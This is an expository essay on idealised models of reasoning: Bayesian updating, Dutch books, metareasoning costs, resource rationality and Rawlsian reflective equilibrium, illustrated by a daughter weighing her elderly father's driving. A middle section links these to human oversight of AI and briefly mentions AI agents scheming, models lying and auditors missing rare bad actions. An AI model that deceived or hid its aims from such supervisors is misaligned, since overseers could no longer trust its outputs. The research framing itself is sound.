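# Idealised models of rational and morally careful human reasoning, and how to test them empirically

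## What a model of good reasoning is, and what a test of one can show

A model of good reasoning is an account of how a person ought to get from a question to an answer. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have built many of them. Some cover questions of fact, such as how far new evidence should change a forecast, and others cover questions of right and wrong. Many hard decisions involve both. Researchers set out what a careful person would do at each step and check whether evidence about real people supports that account.

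For example, Ruth's father is eighty-one and still drives. His car got two scrapes over the winter, and Ruth has to decide whether to do anything about it.

In one version she starts with the scrapes. Both appeared after he had parked in the same narrow garage in the dark, so she can't tell whether his eyesight is failing or the garage is just awkward. She thinks about the people he might hit, and about what he would lose without the car, since the nearest shop is four miles off. She also notices that if he stopped driving, she would have to drive him everywhere, which gives her a motive to find him fit. She decides to ask him to take a driving assessment and to accept the result either way.

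In the other version, she has just read about an elderly driver who killed a cyclist, and she thinks old people shouldn't drive. She asks him to take a driving assessment because she can't face an argument and an examiner could tell him to stop driving for her.

Someone who saw only the request could not tell the careful reasoning from the careless reasoning, but the two can lead to different actions when the facts change. Suppose Ruth learns that a neighbour's van made both scrapes. If she reasoned carefully, she would probably drop the matter, because she has lost her main premise. If she reasoned carelessly, she would make the same request as before, because she relied on the newspaper rather than the scrapes. The newspaper has no bearing on her father's eyesight, and on another morning she might have done nothing.

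A *reasoning chain* is the ordered series of steps by which someone gets from a question to a conclusion, whether spoken, written or silent. An *outcome criterion* is a standard for the answer alone, and a *process criterion* is a standard for the steps. Outcome criteria are easy to apply, and over many questions with known answers they would probably separate careful reasoners from careless ones, because the effects of luck would average out. But Ruth faces only one question, and the moral half of it has no known answer to check against.

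### Normative and descriptive models

A *normative model* is an account of how people ought to reason, while a *descriptive model* is an account of how they do. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a benchmark for language models, draws the same contrast by pairing the questions "who is likely to be selected?" and "who should be selected?" about a single case. If an employer discriminates, an accurate answer to the first question will reproduce the discrimination, but a fair answer to the second won't.

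In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, the psychologist Baron (2012) adds *prescriptive* models, which are designs for improvement, such as a course that teaches better rules of thumb or a pension form whose default option is a diversified portfolio. Baron describes a plan in which researchers use a normative model to find systematic errors, a descriptive model to explain them, and a prescriptive model to reduce them. Programmes designed without this diagnosis can target the wrong problem. Baron's example is a run of programmes that taught people to "think outside the box", although the evidence indicated that a lack of such thinking was not a common obstacle to creativity.

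The normative standards psychologists use vary a lot. For an estimate of a city's population, the standard is the true number. For a set of forecasts, it can be calibration, which means that about 80% of the events someone gave an 80% chance should happen. For related probabilities, it can be coherence. Someone who gives X a 0.6 chance of winning a competition and Y a 0.7 chance has made a mistake whoever wins, because only one of them can win and the two chances add up to more than 1. For choices, it can be dominance, which requires choosing A over B if A is better in some respects and worse in none.

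Comparing a person's estimates with true numbers, or checking their calibration, tests correspondence with the world, while coherence is about whether their answers fit with each other. Baron notes that correspondence standards are usually hard to apply to decisions, because the right decision depends on what the decider values. One could in principle check Ruth's estimate of her father's crash risk against accident records, but the easiest way to check how she weighs his independence against the safety of strangers is to test for coherence. That is a weak test, because someone with terrible values can hold them consistently.

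*Development and necessary norms of reasoning* defines a normative model as a description of the optimal way for a system to function, given its basic goals. This definition works well when everyone agrees on the goal, as in arithmetic, but in moral reasoning people also disagree about the goals.

### What to compute, and by what steps

Most of the standards above specify what counts as a good answer but not the steps for reaching it. Baron observes that one could define good subtraction by its steps (subtract the digits, regroup where necessary), but that most normative models in the psychology of judgement don't define good judgement this way.

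The usual vocabulary for this gap comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision and whose book on it appeared in 1982. Marr held that a full explanation of any information-processing system covers three levels:

- *What the system computes, and why.* In subtraction, the difference between two numbers, because that is the correct change to hand back.
- *By what steps.* Column by column with borrowing, or by counting up from the smaller number.
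- *In what hardware.* A brain, or the circuits of a till.

Marr calls the top level "computational". But Baron uses that word for a norm that spells out a procedure, which in Marr's scheme belongs one level down.

A model of a good reasoning chain belongs mainly at the level of steps. Psychologists often write such models as flow charts. *Forms of explanation and why they may matter* describes a version in which each step turns a representation into an output that the next step may use, and some steps branch on a condition. Ruth's careful chain would fit on such a chart: list the evidence, look for rival explanations of it, list who stands to gain or lose, check for a motive of one's own, then choose. The reason these are good steps has to come from the level above.

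That reason is hard to supply because a standard for judging answers does not translate directly into instructions for reaching them. The main standard for decisions is to maximise expected utility, roughly the average goodness of an option's possible results, weighted by their likelihood. Baron points out that a person who tries to apply this standard in full can do worse by it than someone who uses a simple rule of thumb, because calculation takes time that could be put to other uses. In many cases, researchers should therefore use the standard to judge decisions, even though people should use a different method to make them.

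Baron, however, thinks a utilitarian can often save time by asking which option has the best outcome overall, counting everyone, because with only one principle, there are no conflicts between principles to resolve. A critic would answer that this saves time by leaving out part of the problem. If Ruth owes her father something she doesn't owe strangers, a quick sum of everyone's welfare won't count that obligation.

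### An end state, a procedure or a person

People in this field use the word "ideal" for three different things. The first is an *end state*, the view someone would hold once nothing stood in the way of good thinking. For example, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) describe the ideal answer as the one a person would give with all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and help recognising and avoiding their own biases. They call this "reflective equilibrium", but philosophers usually use that term more narrowly, for a state in which a person has adjusted particular judgements and general principles until they fit each other.

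An ideal can also be a *procedure*, a series of steps that someone with ordinary limits can carry out. Irving and Askell propose one such procedure, debate. Two AI systems argue for rival answers, and a human judge reads the transcript and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. Their hypothesis, which experiments can test, is that the best strategy in this game is to give true and useful answers.

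The ideal can also be an *exemplary reasoner*, a person whose judgement is the standard for everyone else's. Aristotle's person of practical wisdom is the classic example, and a senior doctor whom colleagues consult about difficult cases is an everyday one.

In practice, having one of these doesn't guarantee having the others. An end state gives no instructions. Ruth can't think for ever, and knowing that her unlimited self would get it right doesn't help her this evening. The senior doctor may be unable to state any procedure. The end state also may not exist. Irving and Askell concede that reflective equilibrium may not be well defined for actual humans, and they cite Robert Sugden's objection that a human being is not a perfectly rational agent inside an error-prone psychological shell. If Sugden is right, removing the errors might not leave a definite reasoner.

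How well a procedure works can also depend on the person who runs it. In debate, a biased judge who drops the bias once somebody points it out may reach conclusions that no unaided judge could, but one who enjoys hearing the bias confirmed will reward the debater who plays to it. Irving and Askell say their intuition is that debate improves judges' decisions above some threshold of ability and makes them worse below it.

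### Four questions that evidence can answer

Evidence can bear on a proposed ideal through four questions:

1. Can people come near it?
2. Do those who follow it reach better answers, where someone can check the answers?
3. Do people accept it on reflection?
4. Does it give stable verdicts when irrelevant details change?

Whether people can come near an ideal depends on how they reason at their best. Variation in ordinary behaviour does not refute a norm, according to *Development and necessary norms of reasoning*, but its defenders do need to show that people move towards it as conditions improve. If Ruth reasons carelessly over breakfast but carefully when she has an evening and a sheet of paper, that is evidence for the model of careful reasoning. If nobody got closer to the model with more time, training and information, it might still be a correct standard for grading reasoning, but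 it would be a poor guide to action.

The most persuasive support for a model of good reasoning is evidence that it leads to better answers, and this evidence exists mainly for questions of fact. Researchers can check, for example, whether looking for rival explanations makes medical diagnoses or forecasts more accurate. Concluding that the same habit leads to better moral conclusions is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is reasonable when the moral conclusion rests on facts, as Ruth's partly does, but less secure when two people agree on all the facts and still disagree about the moral question.

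Acceptance on reflection means that people endorse a norm after they have understood it, heard the case against it and seen where their own reasoning departed from it. This test can be applied to moral norms even when there are no agreed correct answers to check against. But people can endorse a norm because the experimenter seems to want them to, or reject a sound one because it implies that they were wrong.

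To test stability, an experimenter varies something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two options or the story on the front page, and sees whether the verdict changes. Someone has to decide beforehand what shouldn't matter. The order of the options is a safe choice, but moral theories disagree about whether it matters that the driver is Ruth's father and not a stranger. A test that treated the relationship as irrelevant would assume one side's answer.

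None of the four tests can prove a norm correct by itself, because bad norms can pass each one. Anyone can follow "Do what you feel like", and "Never interfere with a parent" gives the same verdict whatever is in the newspaper. People will accept a norm that flatters them, and a trick that works on checkable questions may fail on the rest. A norm that did well on all four tests would have much stronger support. But even if people can follow a norm, endorse it and do well by it, concluding that they ought to reason this way requires a premise about what reasoning is for, which no experiment supplies.

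Baron insists that, apart from obvious cases such as questions with a plain right answer, a norm needs a philosophical or mathematical argument that does not rest on how people behave. Otherwise, a researcher who assumes people are rational will derive the norm from their behaviour, find that they satisfy it, and conclude that nothing needs improving. *From Is to Ought*, an editorial on the place of norms in the study of thought, calls Baron's position the "standard picture", but not everyone in the field accepts it. The dispute over deriving norms from behaviour comes up again in the discussion of experiments on reflection.

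### Why AI researchers ask

Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements. In a common method, a person compares two outputs from a model and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs of the preferred kind. Like Ruth's request, the mark records an answer but not the reasoning behind it, so developers can't tell from the data whether the person judged carefully.

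The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has made this a research topic. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, names several ways in which human judges can introduce systematic error into training, among them idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the institute, sort the weaknesses of human supervision into five bottlenecks:

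- *Biased and context-sensitive judgement.* A related workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, gives examples: an irrelevant third option shifts the preference between two others, an arbitrary number drags an estimate towards it, and people stop searching at the first answer that seems good enough.
- *Plural and contested values.* Values differ between people and cultures, and they change over time.
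- *Limited attention and throughput.* An auditor who watches a stream of AI actions, nearly all of them harmless, will struggle to stay alert for the rare bad one.
- *Limited counterfactual reasoning*, meaning reasoning about what would have happened if things had gone differently.
- *Expertise-limited verification.* A judge may be unable to tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run.

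Contested values differ from bias and inattention because there may be no right answer when two informed people want different things. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to survive even ideal reflection. Bias and inattention are errors, which implies a right answer that the judge missed. The agenda makes this assumption explicit in its work on systematic error, where it takes the quality of an AI system's output to be knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it at the time.

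Several of the agenda's open problems are versions of the four questions. UK AISI wants to know whether more time to reflect improves raters' judgements enough to justify collecting fewer of them. It also proposes testing stability by making small changes to the inputs of an oversight method with human participants and seeing whether the results change drastically. The agenda lists no earlier work on this.

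*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people supervise AI, using 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. The researchers chose tasks that have reliable reference answers and on which both people and models make mistakes. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. Committees of other raters, who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right on 61.7%. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, however, committees were right 20.6% of the time with the suggestions and 36.7% without. The groups took part in separate studies with no established random assignment, so something other than the suggestions may explain part of the gap. Still, committees with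 nearly the same overall accuracy differed widely in how often they caught Sonnet's errors, which are the ones a supervisor most needs to catch.

Some tasks have no reference answer. One proposal for supervising difficult AI work is to break it into parts that people can judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that some parts will still require judgements on which experts will disagree. Its example is deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming (hiding its real aims). A wrong decision could invalidate any safety assessment that cites the experiment. When nobody can check the answer, a supervisor has to rely mostly on the reasoning steps. This is one reason researchers have begun to score reasoning against criteria written by experts.

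Some researchers are instead motivated by concern for the people who use AI systems. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that in many high-stakes settings an AI system should reason similarly to its users and report that reasoning faithfully. Many of the users they surveyed called such a match "essential" when the system's rationale mattered to them. But people don't always reason well. A system that copied Ruth on the morning of the newspaper story would copy her careless chain of reasoning, so anyone who wants AI to reason like its users has to decide whether it should reason as they actually do or as they would at their best.

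## Models of rational reasoning: consistency, evidence and the cost of thinking

Probability theory gives the most precise account of good reasoning about facts. It covers how confident to be in a claim and how much a piece of evidence should change that confidence. Psychologists and computer scientists have built other models for deciding what to look for and when to stop looking, which probability theory doesn't cover.

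### Bayes' rule

Bayesians measure how strongly a person believes a claim with a number from 0 to 1, called her *credence*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives two core norms for credences. *Probabilism* applies to the credences she holds at a single moment. If exactly one of several possibilities is true, her credences in them should be non-negative and add up to 1, and her credence in any claim should equal the total for the possibilities in which it is true. According to *conditionalisation*, when she learns something, she should give zero credence to every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scale up her credences in the others by a common factor so that they add up to 1 again.

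Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that her father's eyesight is too poor for driving. A screening test comes out positive for 80% of people whose eyesight is too poor and for 10% of people whose eyesight is fine. Before he takes it, her credences look like this:

| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Eyesight too poor | 8% | 2% |
| Eyesight fine | 9% | 81% |

His test is positive. That rules out the right-hand column and leaves 8% and 9%, which she scales up to 47% and 53%. She should now think his eyesight is slightly more likely to be fine than not.

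*Bayes' rule* gives the same answer in one line. If H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E, then:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

Here that is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.09), or about 0.47. Someone who answers "80%" has confused the chance of a positive test given poor eyesight with the chance of poor eyesight given a positive test, and has ignored how rare poor eyesight is.

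Ruth can apply the rule again to new evidence. A positive result is eight times as likely if his eyesight is too poor as if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9. A positive result from a second test with the same error rates would raise them to 64:9, or about 88%, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. The two scrapes on the car aren't independent. If the garage is awkward enough to cause one scrape, a second is not very surprising, so Ruth would be wrong to give it full weight.

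### Why obey the rule?

The best-known argument for these norms is about betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. If her credences set the prices she finds fair, she will pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay, so she spends $105 to get $100. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*. The encyclopedia's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability is open to one, while someone whose prices obey those laws is not, given some restrictions on the bets.

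The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to learning. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) summarises the result that, in certain natural learning situations, a bookmaker can exploit an agent who follows any updating rule other than conditionalisation.

To see how, suppose Ruth plans to jump to 80% if the test is positive. Before the test, she would accept $47 as a fair price for a bet that pays $100 if her father's eyesight is too poor and is cancelled if the test is negative. A bookmaker buys this bet from her for $47. If the test is positive, she will buy it back for $80, losing $33. The bookmaker also sells her, for about $5.60, a side bet that pays $33 if the test is positive. She considers that price fair because she gives a positive test a 17% chance. If the test is positive, the side bet covers her $33 loss. If it is negative, the first bet is cancelled and the side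 bet pays nothing. Either way, she loses the $5.60 she paid for the side bet.

One objection is that Ruth can refuse to bet. Another is that if a bookmaker took the other side of all these bets, she would be guaranteed a profit, an arrangement the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech book". A third is that the trick against her updating works only if she has settled on her plan in advance. If she has no plan and overreacts on the day, the bookmaker can't work out beforehand which bets to offer her.

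Defenders usually reply that the lost money is only a symptom. Ruth regards each bet as fair, yet she could work out from her own credences that the bets together must lose money, so her evaluations conflict even if she never meets a bookmaker. This seems to be the better version of the argument, though it still assumes that a rational person's credences determine the prices at which she finds bets fair.

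*A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (Joyce, 1998) gives an argument about accuracy that does not need this assumption. One measure of accuracy gives a true claim the value 1 and a false one the value 0, and penalises each credence by the square of its distance from that value. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation gets an average penalty of 0.10 if the claim is true and 0.50 if it is false. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, her penalty would be lower in both cases, at 0.09 and 0.49. Joyce proves that, for any measure of accuracy that meets certain conditions, if a set of credences breaks the laws of probability, some other set obeys them and is more accurate in every possible world.

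The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a similar argument for conditionalisation by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace. They prove that if someone knows she will learn which one of several exclusive possibilities is true, the plan with the highest expected accuracy, according to her present credences, is to conditionalise.

These arguments show that incoherent credences are faulty, but not which credence to change. The same entry discusses a case from Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson, in which someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, but has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. On the squared-distance measure, every set of credences that is guaranteed to be more accurate than hers has a value other than 0.7 for heads, which conflicts with what she knows. The sensible repair is to lower her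 credence in tails to 0.3, even though this would make her less accurate if the coin landed tails. So a person who notices that her credences are incoherent has to check them against her evidence to find which one to change.

### What Bayes' rule leaves out

Bayes' rule needs a starting probability, the *prior*. If Ruth had started at 1% instead of 10%, the positive test would have raised her probability to about 7%, and if she had started at 50%, to 89%. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent prior. Objective Bayesians also require the prior to be free from bias, by which they mean, roughly, spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. Ruth could look up how common poor eyesight is among drivers of eighty-one, but she would still have to decide how typical her father is.

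The rule also applies only to possibilities that the reasoner already has in mind. In the earlier story, a neighbour's van had made both scrapes. If Ruth's list contained only "failing eyesight" and "awkward garage", she could update perfectly on everything she saw and never consider the van. Thinking of the van adds a possibility to her list, whereas conditionalisation only removes possibilities and rescales the rest. She could reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of", but then she would need to estimate how likely two scrapes are given an unknown explanation, and it's hard to see how she could.

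The rule also doesn't cover the order in which to check evidence. A perfect Bayesian ends up with the same credences whether she hears about the garage before or after the eye test. But the order matters a lot to someone with one free evening, because she may never get to the evidence she leaves for later.

### Search and inference

Baron, in *Thinking and Deciding*, a textbook, sets out a *search-inference framework* that covers more of the chain. The thinker searches for three kinds of thing:

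- *Possibilities*, which are candidate answers. Ruth could do nothing, ask her father to stop driving, ask him to take an assessment, or ask him to drive only in daylight.
- *Evidence* that bears on them, such as the scrapes, the garage and the eye test.
- *Goals*, the criteria for judging the possibilities. Hers include the safety of strangers, her father's independence and her own free time.

In inference, the thinker uses the evidence to strengthen or weaken each possibility in light of the goals. Bayes' rule is one standard for part of this step. What the thinker finds in one search also guides the others. Once Ruth thinks of her father's independence as a goal, she has a reason to look for options that preserve it, which may be how she comes up with daylight driving.

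So far the framework only describes thinking. Careless Ruth also searches and infers, but her search ends at a newspaper story. Baron gets a norm by applying decision theory to the framework, asking which way of searching and inferring would best serve the thinker's goals. *People who endorse actively open-minded thinking (AOT) are sensitive to cues* (Baron and High, 2019) lists what a thinker can adjust: how long to think, whether to search for or against the answers that already look strong, how much weight to give what turns up, and how confident to be. Baron calls doing these things well *actively open-minded thinking*. A person should stop when further thinking would take more time and effort than it is worth, treat the possible conclusions fairly, and match her confidence to the amount and balance of the evidence.

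Most of the faults Baron has in mind are forms of favouritism. In the Penn Almanac's *Talk About Teaching*, a column for university teachers, he describes people who search and infer in ways that favour a possibility because it is already strong or because they prefer it, and who then feel more confident than their search justifies. One of the column's examples is the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, which the psychologist Irving Janis traced to this sort of thinking. Baron calls the remedy "actively" open-minded thinking because it takes effort. *Why teach thinking?* (Baron, 1993) says that the thinker has to search for reasons why an initial conclusion might be wrong.

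A biased search for evidence can make a conclusion unreliable even when every inference looks sound. Suppose Ruth doesn't want to become her father's chauffeur. She rides with him on five sunny afternoons, he drives well each time, and after each trip she raises her credence that he is fit to drive. But if the problem is his night vision, he would have driven well on those afternoons anyway, so she has learned almost nothing about it. An ideal Bayesian would allow for how Ruth chose the trips. A person who wants a particular answer may well not notice the need to, so a separate norm about where to look for evidence is useful.

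A fair search can end in a one-sided conclusion. If Ruth looks hard for evidence on both sides and nearly all of it points to failing eyesight, she should conclude that his eyesight is failing. A fair search can also give some ideas less time than others, since some are too unlikely to be worth spending an evening on.

Baron and High measured how far people accept this standard with ten statements, such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" (agreement lowers the score). They then tested whether people who accept it also use it to judge others. In one study, 100 American adults rated eight pairs of political statements. In each pair, only one version conceded something to the other side, for example that Obamacare had helped some citizens. The more strongly people endorsed open-minded thinking, the more they trusted the version with the concession over the one without it (a correlation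 of 0.36). In a second study, another 100 adults compared overconfident claims with cautious ones, such as a scientist saying that an earthquake "won't happen" or "is unlikely". People who endorsed open-minded thinking more strongly again tended to favour the cautious version more, with correlations of 0.36 for trust in the speaker and 0.47 for the credibility of the statement.

These are moderate correlations from small samples, but they matter because people get much of their reasoning about medicine and politics from others. They suggest that people who hold the standard apply it when choosing whom to believe. But a concession is easy to add to a statement, so a speaker who has not thought fairly could earn the same trust. The studies also didn't test whether open-minded thinkers reach better answers. Research on forecasters' thinking styles addresses that question more directly.

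There is a further gap for moral questions. Ruth's wish to avoid extra driving is one of the goals her search turns up. Actively open-minded thinking requires her to keep that wish from affecting how she interprets the scrapes, but it doesn't settle how much the wish should count in her decision, or whether it should count at all against a cyclist's safety.

### The value of another minute's thought

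"Stop when the costs exceed the benefits" is useful advice only if the thinker can estimate both. That estimate is part of *metareasoning*, which means monitoring and controlling one's own reasoning, including the choice of method and of when to stop. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave it a mathematical form in *Do the Right Thing* (1991), a book on designing machines that have to act in limited time. They treated a piece of thinking as an action with a price:

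Value of a computation = expected value of the choice made after it − value of the choice one would make now − cost of the computation

For example, suppose Ruth is about to ask for the assessment, and she thinks another minute of thought would give her a 20% chance of finding an option worth 6 units more than the assessment, on whatever scale she uses to value outcomes. If she finds nothing, she can still ask for the assessment, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units. If spending the minute loses her 0.5 units, the expected net gain is 0.7 and she should keep thinking.

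This gives a stopping rule: continue while the next computation has a positive value, then act. Usually the easy ideas come first, so the chance of success falls. If it halves each minute and she hasn't yet found anything better, the sums go like this:

| Minute | Chance of finding the better option | Expected gain | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
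| 3 | 5% | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

She should think for two minutes and then make the request. The break-even chance is 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 8%. If she finds the better option in the first minute, she should recalculate, because less room for improvement remains.

*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu 1999), a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, lists two cases in which computing is pointless. In one, the time lost outweighs the gain, as in Ruth's third minute. In the other, the result can't change the decision. If Ruth would ask for an assessment at any credence above 5%, working out whether the right figure is 47% or 49% would make her beliefs more accurate but would be wasted effort. The value of a computation therefore differs from Joyce's standard, under which greater accuracy is always an improvement.

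Looking only one minute ahead can also make a person stop too soon. Suppose comparing two driving assessments takes three minutes and has a 60% chance of revealing an option worth 6 more. If we deduct 0.5 for each minute of thinking, the whole comparison has an expected value of 3.6 − 1.5 = 2.1. But the first minute alone reveals nothing, so its value is −0.5, and someone who applied the rule minute by minute would never start. A better rule compares whole plans of thinking, but there are many more plans to consider.

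Horvitz and Breese (1990) point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that the resources a system uses to decide how to solve a problem are no longer available for solving it. If Ruth spends ten minutes working out whether to think for another minute, she uses more time than the decision could save. Taken literally, the stopping rule would also need a second rule for how long to spend applying it.

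### Resource rationality

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the same idea to human psychology and offer a way out of this regress. They consider only methods that a human brain can carry out, such as recalling something from memory, which rules out applying Bayes' theorem in full. They define the best of these methods for a given situation as the one whose result has the highest expected value, after subtracting the expected value of what the person gives up by spending time and attention on it.

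On their account, people almost never do this calculation themselves. Evolution, childhood development and practice have mostly done it for them, leaving them with simple rules that work well enough in the situations they usually meet. One such rule is *satisficing*, Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles to choose from. The second gamble's payoffs all lie between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the other five, though she may have missed a better one. Andrew Caplin and colleagues have shown that, for certain problems in which gathering information takes time or effort, satisficing is the best available strategy, provided the person adjusts what counts as good enough.

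So reasoning that looks lazy beside the Bayesian ideal may be good once we count the cost of thinking. But a theorist could use this to excuse almost anything. Suppose someone doesn't think even for the first minute in the table above. By the figures given, that is a mistake worth 0.7. Nobody can observe her cost of thinking, though, and if a theorist sets it at 1.3 instead of 0.5, the minute has a value of −0.1 and she was right not to think. Some assumed cost will justify stopping at nearly any point. If theorists may choose the cost after seeing the behaviour, they can't use the model to identify mistakes, so it is useless as a norm.

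Researchers have to fix the cost of thinking in advance or measure it separately. In a laboratory, they can charge a fee for each piece of information, or pay people by results over a fixed period so that each second spent on a question has a known cost in lost earnings. Psychologists have done this with simple judgements, such as whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right. In the standard model of this task, a person adds up the evidence for each side until the difference reaches a threshold, then answers. Rafal Bogacz and colleagues worked out which threshold earns the most points per second. According to Lieder and Griffiths, comparisons with that optimum show that people gather too much evidence before they answer.

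This result is a good answer to the charge that the model can be used to justify any behaviour, because by the model's standard people answered too slowly, the opposite of the mistake psychologists usually complain about. A theorist could still defend them by supposing that they dislike being wrong more than the points reflect. That may be true, but the theorist would need evidence of the dislike other than the slow answers it is meant to explain.

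Lieder and Griffiths build part of this safeguard into their method. The researcher states the problem, assumes a set of mental operations and their costs, derives the best way to solve the problem with those operations, and compares the predictions with behaviour. If there is a large mismatch, the researcher revises the assumptions. The researcher may stop with a mismatch still in place after a reasonable attempt to model the constraints from the available evidence, and the mismatch then counts as a finding that people fall short. But a researcher could also keep revising the assumptions until the mismatch disappears. The revised costs are convincing only if they also predict behaviour in a new task, and researchers have tried to check this in tests of how people plan ahead.

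It is not entirely clear whether Lieder and Griffiths mean resource rationality as a norm. They write that the underlying idea provides "a realistic normative standard" for people's strategies, but they also say they did not design it as a new standard for assessing human judgements. In their reply to critics, they describe it as an advance in method that researchers can use to study how people think and how their thinking could improve.

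Anyone who does use it as a norm has to decide which limits to treat as fixed. At breakfast, with a few minutes and no paper, Ruth's careless reasoning might be about the best she can manage. But she could wait until the evening, write things down, or ask an optician, so a model that treats her limits at breakfast as fixed sets the standard too low.

Ruth also has to decide whose gains and losses to count. Thinking takes up her evening, while much of the benefit of a better decision goes to her father and to strangers on the road. Suppose the better option is worth 6 when everyone counts equally, but only 1 to Ruth herself. If she counts only her own interests, the first minute of thinking has a value of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so she should not start. If she counts everyone's equally, it has a value of 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The stopping rule works with either figure, so choosing between them requires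 a model of moral reasoning.

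## Moral reasoning as mutual adjustment of principles and judgements

Ruth still has to decide how much her own evenings should count against a cyclist's safety. She can look at other cases where she feels sure what someone ought to do, find a principle that fits them, and apply it to her own case. If the principle gives an answer she can't accept, she can change the principle or reconsider the answer. This is called reflective equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

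### Rawls's competent judges

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, published an early version in 1951, in a paper called *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He wanted to justify moral principles in roughly the way people justify rules of inductive reasoning, by showing that they fit the conclusions careful investigators accept. So he first had to say who counts as careful. For Rawls, a *competent judge*:

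- has at least average intelligence;
- knows what an ordinary intelligent person knows about the world and the usual results of common actions;
- is reasonable, which means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and trying to allow for one's own prejudices;
- has a sympathetic grasp of the interests in conflict, from experience or imagination.

Rawls's list of requirements for judges doesn't include any moral opinions. If he had required judges to hold the right principles, he couldn't have used their judgements to find out which principles are right.

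Rawls counted a competent judge's judgement as *considered* only if it met several conditions. The judge must not stand to gain or suffer from the verdict. The case must be a real conflict of interests, and the judge must have looked into the facts and given each side a fair hearing. The judge must feel certain of the verdict, and other competent judges must tend to agree with it. Finally, the judge must not have reached it by consciously applying a principle. Otherwise, a panel of utilitarians could derive every verdict from utilitarianism and then cite those verdicts as evidence for it.

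Ruth's opinion of her father's driving does not meet these conditions, because she would have to drive him everywhere if he stopped. Her opinion of a colleague in the same position could meet them.

A set of principles passes Rawls's main test if someone who applied it case by case, without relying on intuition, would reach the same verdicts as the competent judges. He also wanted competent judges to accept the principles after open discussion, and to find the principles' answers to hard cases acceptable. Finally, he thought good principles should sometimes override considered judgements, so a judge who sees that a principle conflicts with one of hers may decide that the judgement was mistaken.

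The requirement of certainty is the most doubtful part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who is somewhat drawn to equality and liberty but has little confidence in those values. If he considered only the judgements he was confident in, he would exclude the ones most likely to correct his views.

### Reflective equilibrium

Nelson Goodman, another American philosopher, described a similar back-and-forth for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). On his account, we justify a rule of inference by showing that it agrees with the inferences we accept, and we justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules. When a rule and an inference conflict, we give up whichever we are more willing to lose. Goodman admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous.

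Rawls named the method "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). By then he had a shorter account of considered judgements, which required the person judging to have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. He also let people start with judgements at any level of generality, from verdicts on single cases to broad convictions.

Suppose Ruth is confident that her colleague was wrong to let his half-blind mother keep driving just to save himself the trips. She tries the principle "Don't put strangers at risk to save yourself trouble". But she drives to the shop when she could walk, which puts strangers at a small risk for her own convenience, and she doesn't think that is wrong. She could stop driving to the shop, but she instead changes the principle so that it forbids only serious risks. Now her father's case depends on how serious the risk is, which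 is partly a question for the optician. Psychologists have tested whether people revise their principles after a counterexample, and how well a model of coherence fits people's judgements.

In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match her starting judgements and changes those judgements only to smooth out irregularities. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and his follower Norman Daniels preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics, such as psychology. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach wide equilibrium.

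### A formal model

Philosophers argued for decades about whether this method works without agreeing on what it was. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, wrote a version that a computer can run. It has these parts:

- *The sentence pool* is a fixed set of sentences about the topic. For every sentence it also contains the negation. A fixed list of valid arguments says which sentences follow from which.
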